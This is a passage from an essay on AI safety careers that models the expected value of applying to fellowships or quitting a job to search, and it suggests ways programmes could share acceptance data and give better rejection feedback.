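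People with an established profession may be able to bring safety work into it. A lawyer could specialise in liability for AI systems, and a civil servant could move to the team that writes AI rules. 80,000 Hours argued in 2018 that universities, government and companies could absorb far more people than the effective altruism movement's own nonprofits. *Thank You For Your Time*, a 2024 study of people looking for jobs in the movement, also suggests considering a wider range of employers. However, advisers know less about these jobs, so people have to judge for themselves how useful the work would be. Some employers may also have no interest in AI safety and give staff little time for it.

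### Two decisions

A student is considering five fellowships. Each application takes nine hours, which the student values at £20 an hour, so all five cost £900. The chance of getting into each is 3%. A place would be worth £12,500 to the student, including £4,000 for the good they would do. Since somebody else would probably do 90% of that good anyway, the value falls to £8,900.

If the five results were independent, the student would have a 14% chance of at least one place, and applying would be worth about £360 after costs. But the results are probably related, like those of Alice's applications in the career-change model. Suppose one in five students with this record has a 15% chance at each programme and the rest have none. The chance of at least one place is then 11%, and applying is worth only £90. If the student valued their time at £25 an hour instead of £20, applying to all five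 wouldn't be worthwhile.

The length of the first stage changes the answer more. Suppose each programme has a two-hour first stage that a quarter of applicants pass, and only those who pass do the remaining seven hours of work. The expected cost of all five applications falls from £900 to £375, and applying is worth about £600. The student should therefore start with programmes that have short first stages. If suitable students pass a first stage 80% of the time, a student who fails the first two has only about a 1% chance of being suitable, and should stop applying and spend the time on coursework or a small project.

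A senior engineer who, like Alice, gives $18,000 a year to charity has a harder choice. Quitting to search for six months would cost them $25,000 in savings and $9,000 in missed donations. They guess it would give them a 20% chance of a job, compared with 12% if they applied in the evenings. If they got a job, they would stay for three years and stop donating. If they don't quit, they can give the $25,000 away.

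The table shows the expected good from each plan, measured in dollars donated to effective charities, compared with the engineer keeping their current job and savings. It leaves out any pay cut, and the engineer has to decide whether they can afford one.

| What the engineer would add each year beyond the next-best candidate | Keep the job, donate the savings | Apply in the evenings, donate the savings | Quit and search |
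|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $25,000 | $25,700 | −$7,800 |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $54,500 | $40,200 |
| $300,000 | $25,000 | $126,500 | $160,200 |

If the next-best candidate is almost as good, the engineer has little reason to apply, because the new job would barely make up for the lost donations. If the engineer's advantage over that candidate is worth $100,000 a year, they should apply without quitting, which fits 80,000 Hours' advice to apply right now. Quitting becomes the best plan only when the advantage is worth more than about $160,000 a year, which is more plausible for someone who could lead a team that has no leader. Quitting would also be less attractive if searching full time raised their chance of getting a job by less than eight percentage points.

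The engineer can't know how good the next candidate is, but the employer may. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The engineer can ask this before leaving their current job. If the employer would leave the post empty, the case for switching is much stronger than if it has three good candidates.

### What programmes can do

Programmes and employers hold much of the information that applicants lack. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2018 that employers publish how many people typically apply for each job they fill. Some have released data. The Centre for Effective Altruism published figures on 12 vacancies from 2021 and 2022, and Pivotal gives an estimate of its acceptance rate.

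A single acceptance rate can mislead, however. Suppose a fellowship accepts 40 of 1,000 applicants. If 25 of the 40 come from the 100 applicants with published research, that group has a 25% chance and everyone else has less than 2%. Publishing only the overall rate of 4% would discourage the first group and give the second too much hope. Publishing rates by background and by stage would help both, if the groups are large enough to protect people's privacy.

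Programmes can also ask applicants for less work at the start. *On failing to get EA jobs*, by a rejected applicant, argues that if only a tenth of applicants will reach the second round, the first shouldn't include a test that takes hours. But selectors would then have less evidence for their first cut, so they may reject more people who are suitable.

A 2026 review of rejection letters from more than twenty organisations found that almost all encouraged people to reapply. Nearly half recommended BlueDot's courses, which are little use to people who have already taken them. The best letters gave different applicants different advice. ML4Good, an introductory training programme, has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington. Writing individual feedback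 takes staff time and can carry legal risks, but telling people that they narrowly missed a place or applied to the wrong track takes little effort.

The review also proposes that programmes refer narrowly rejected applicants to each other. Programmes would need to trust each other's judgement and get applicants' consent to share their data. Referrals could fill the places that some fellowships leave empty, but they wouldn't help when every suitable programme is full.
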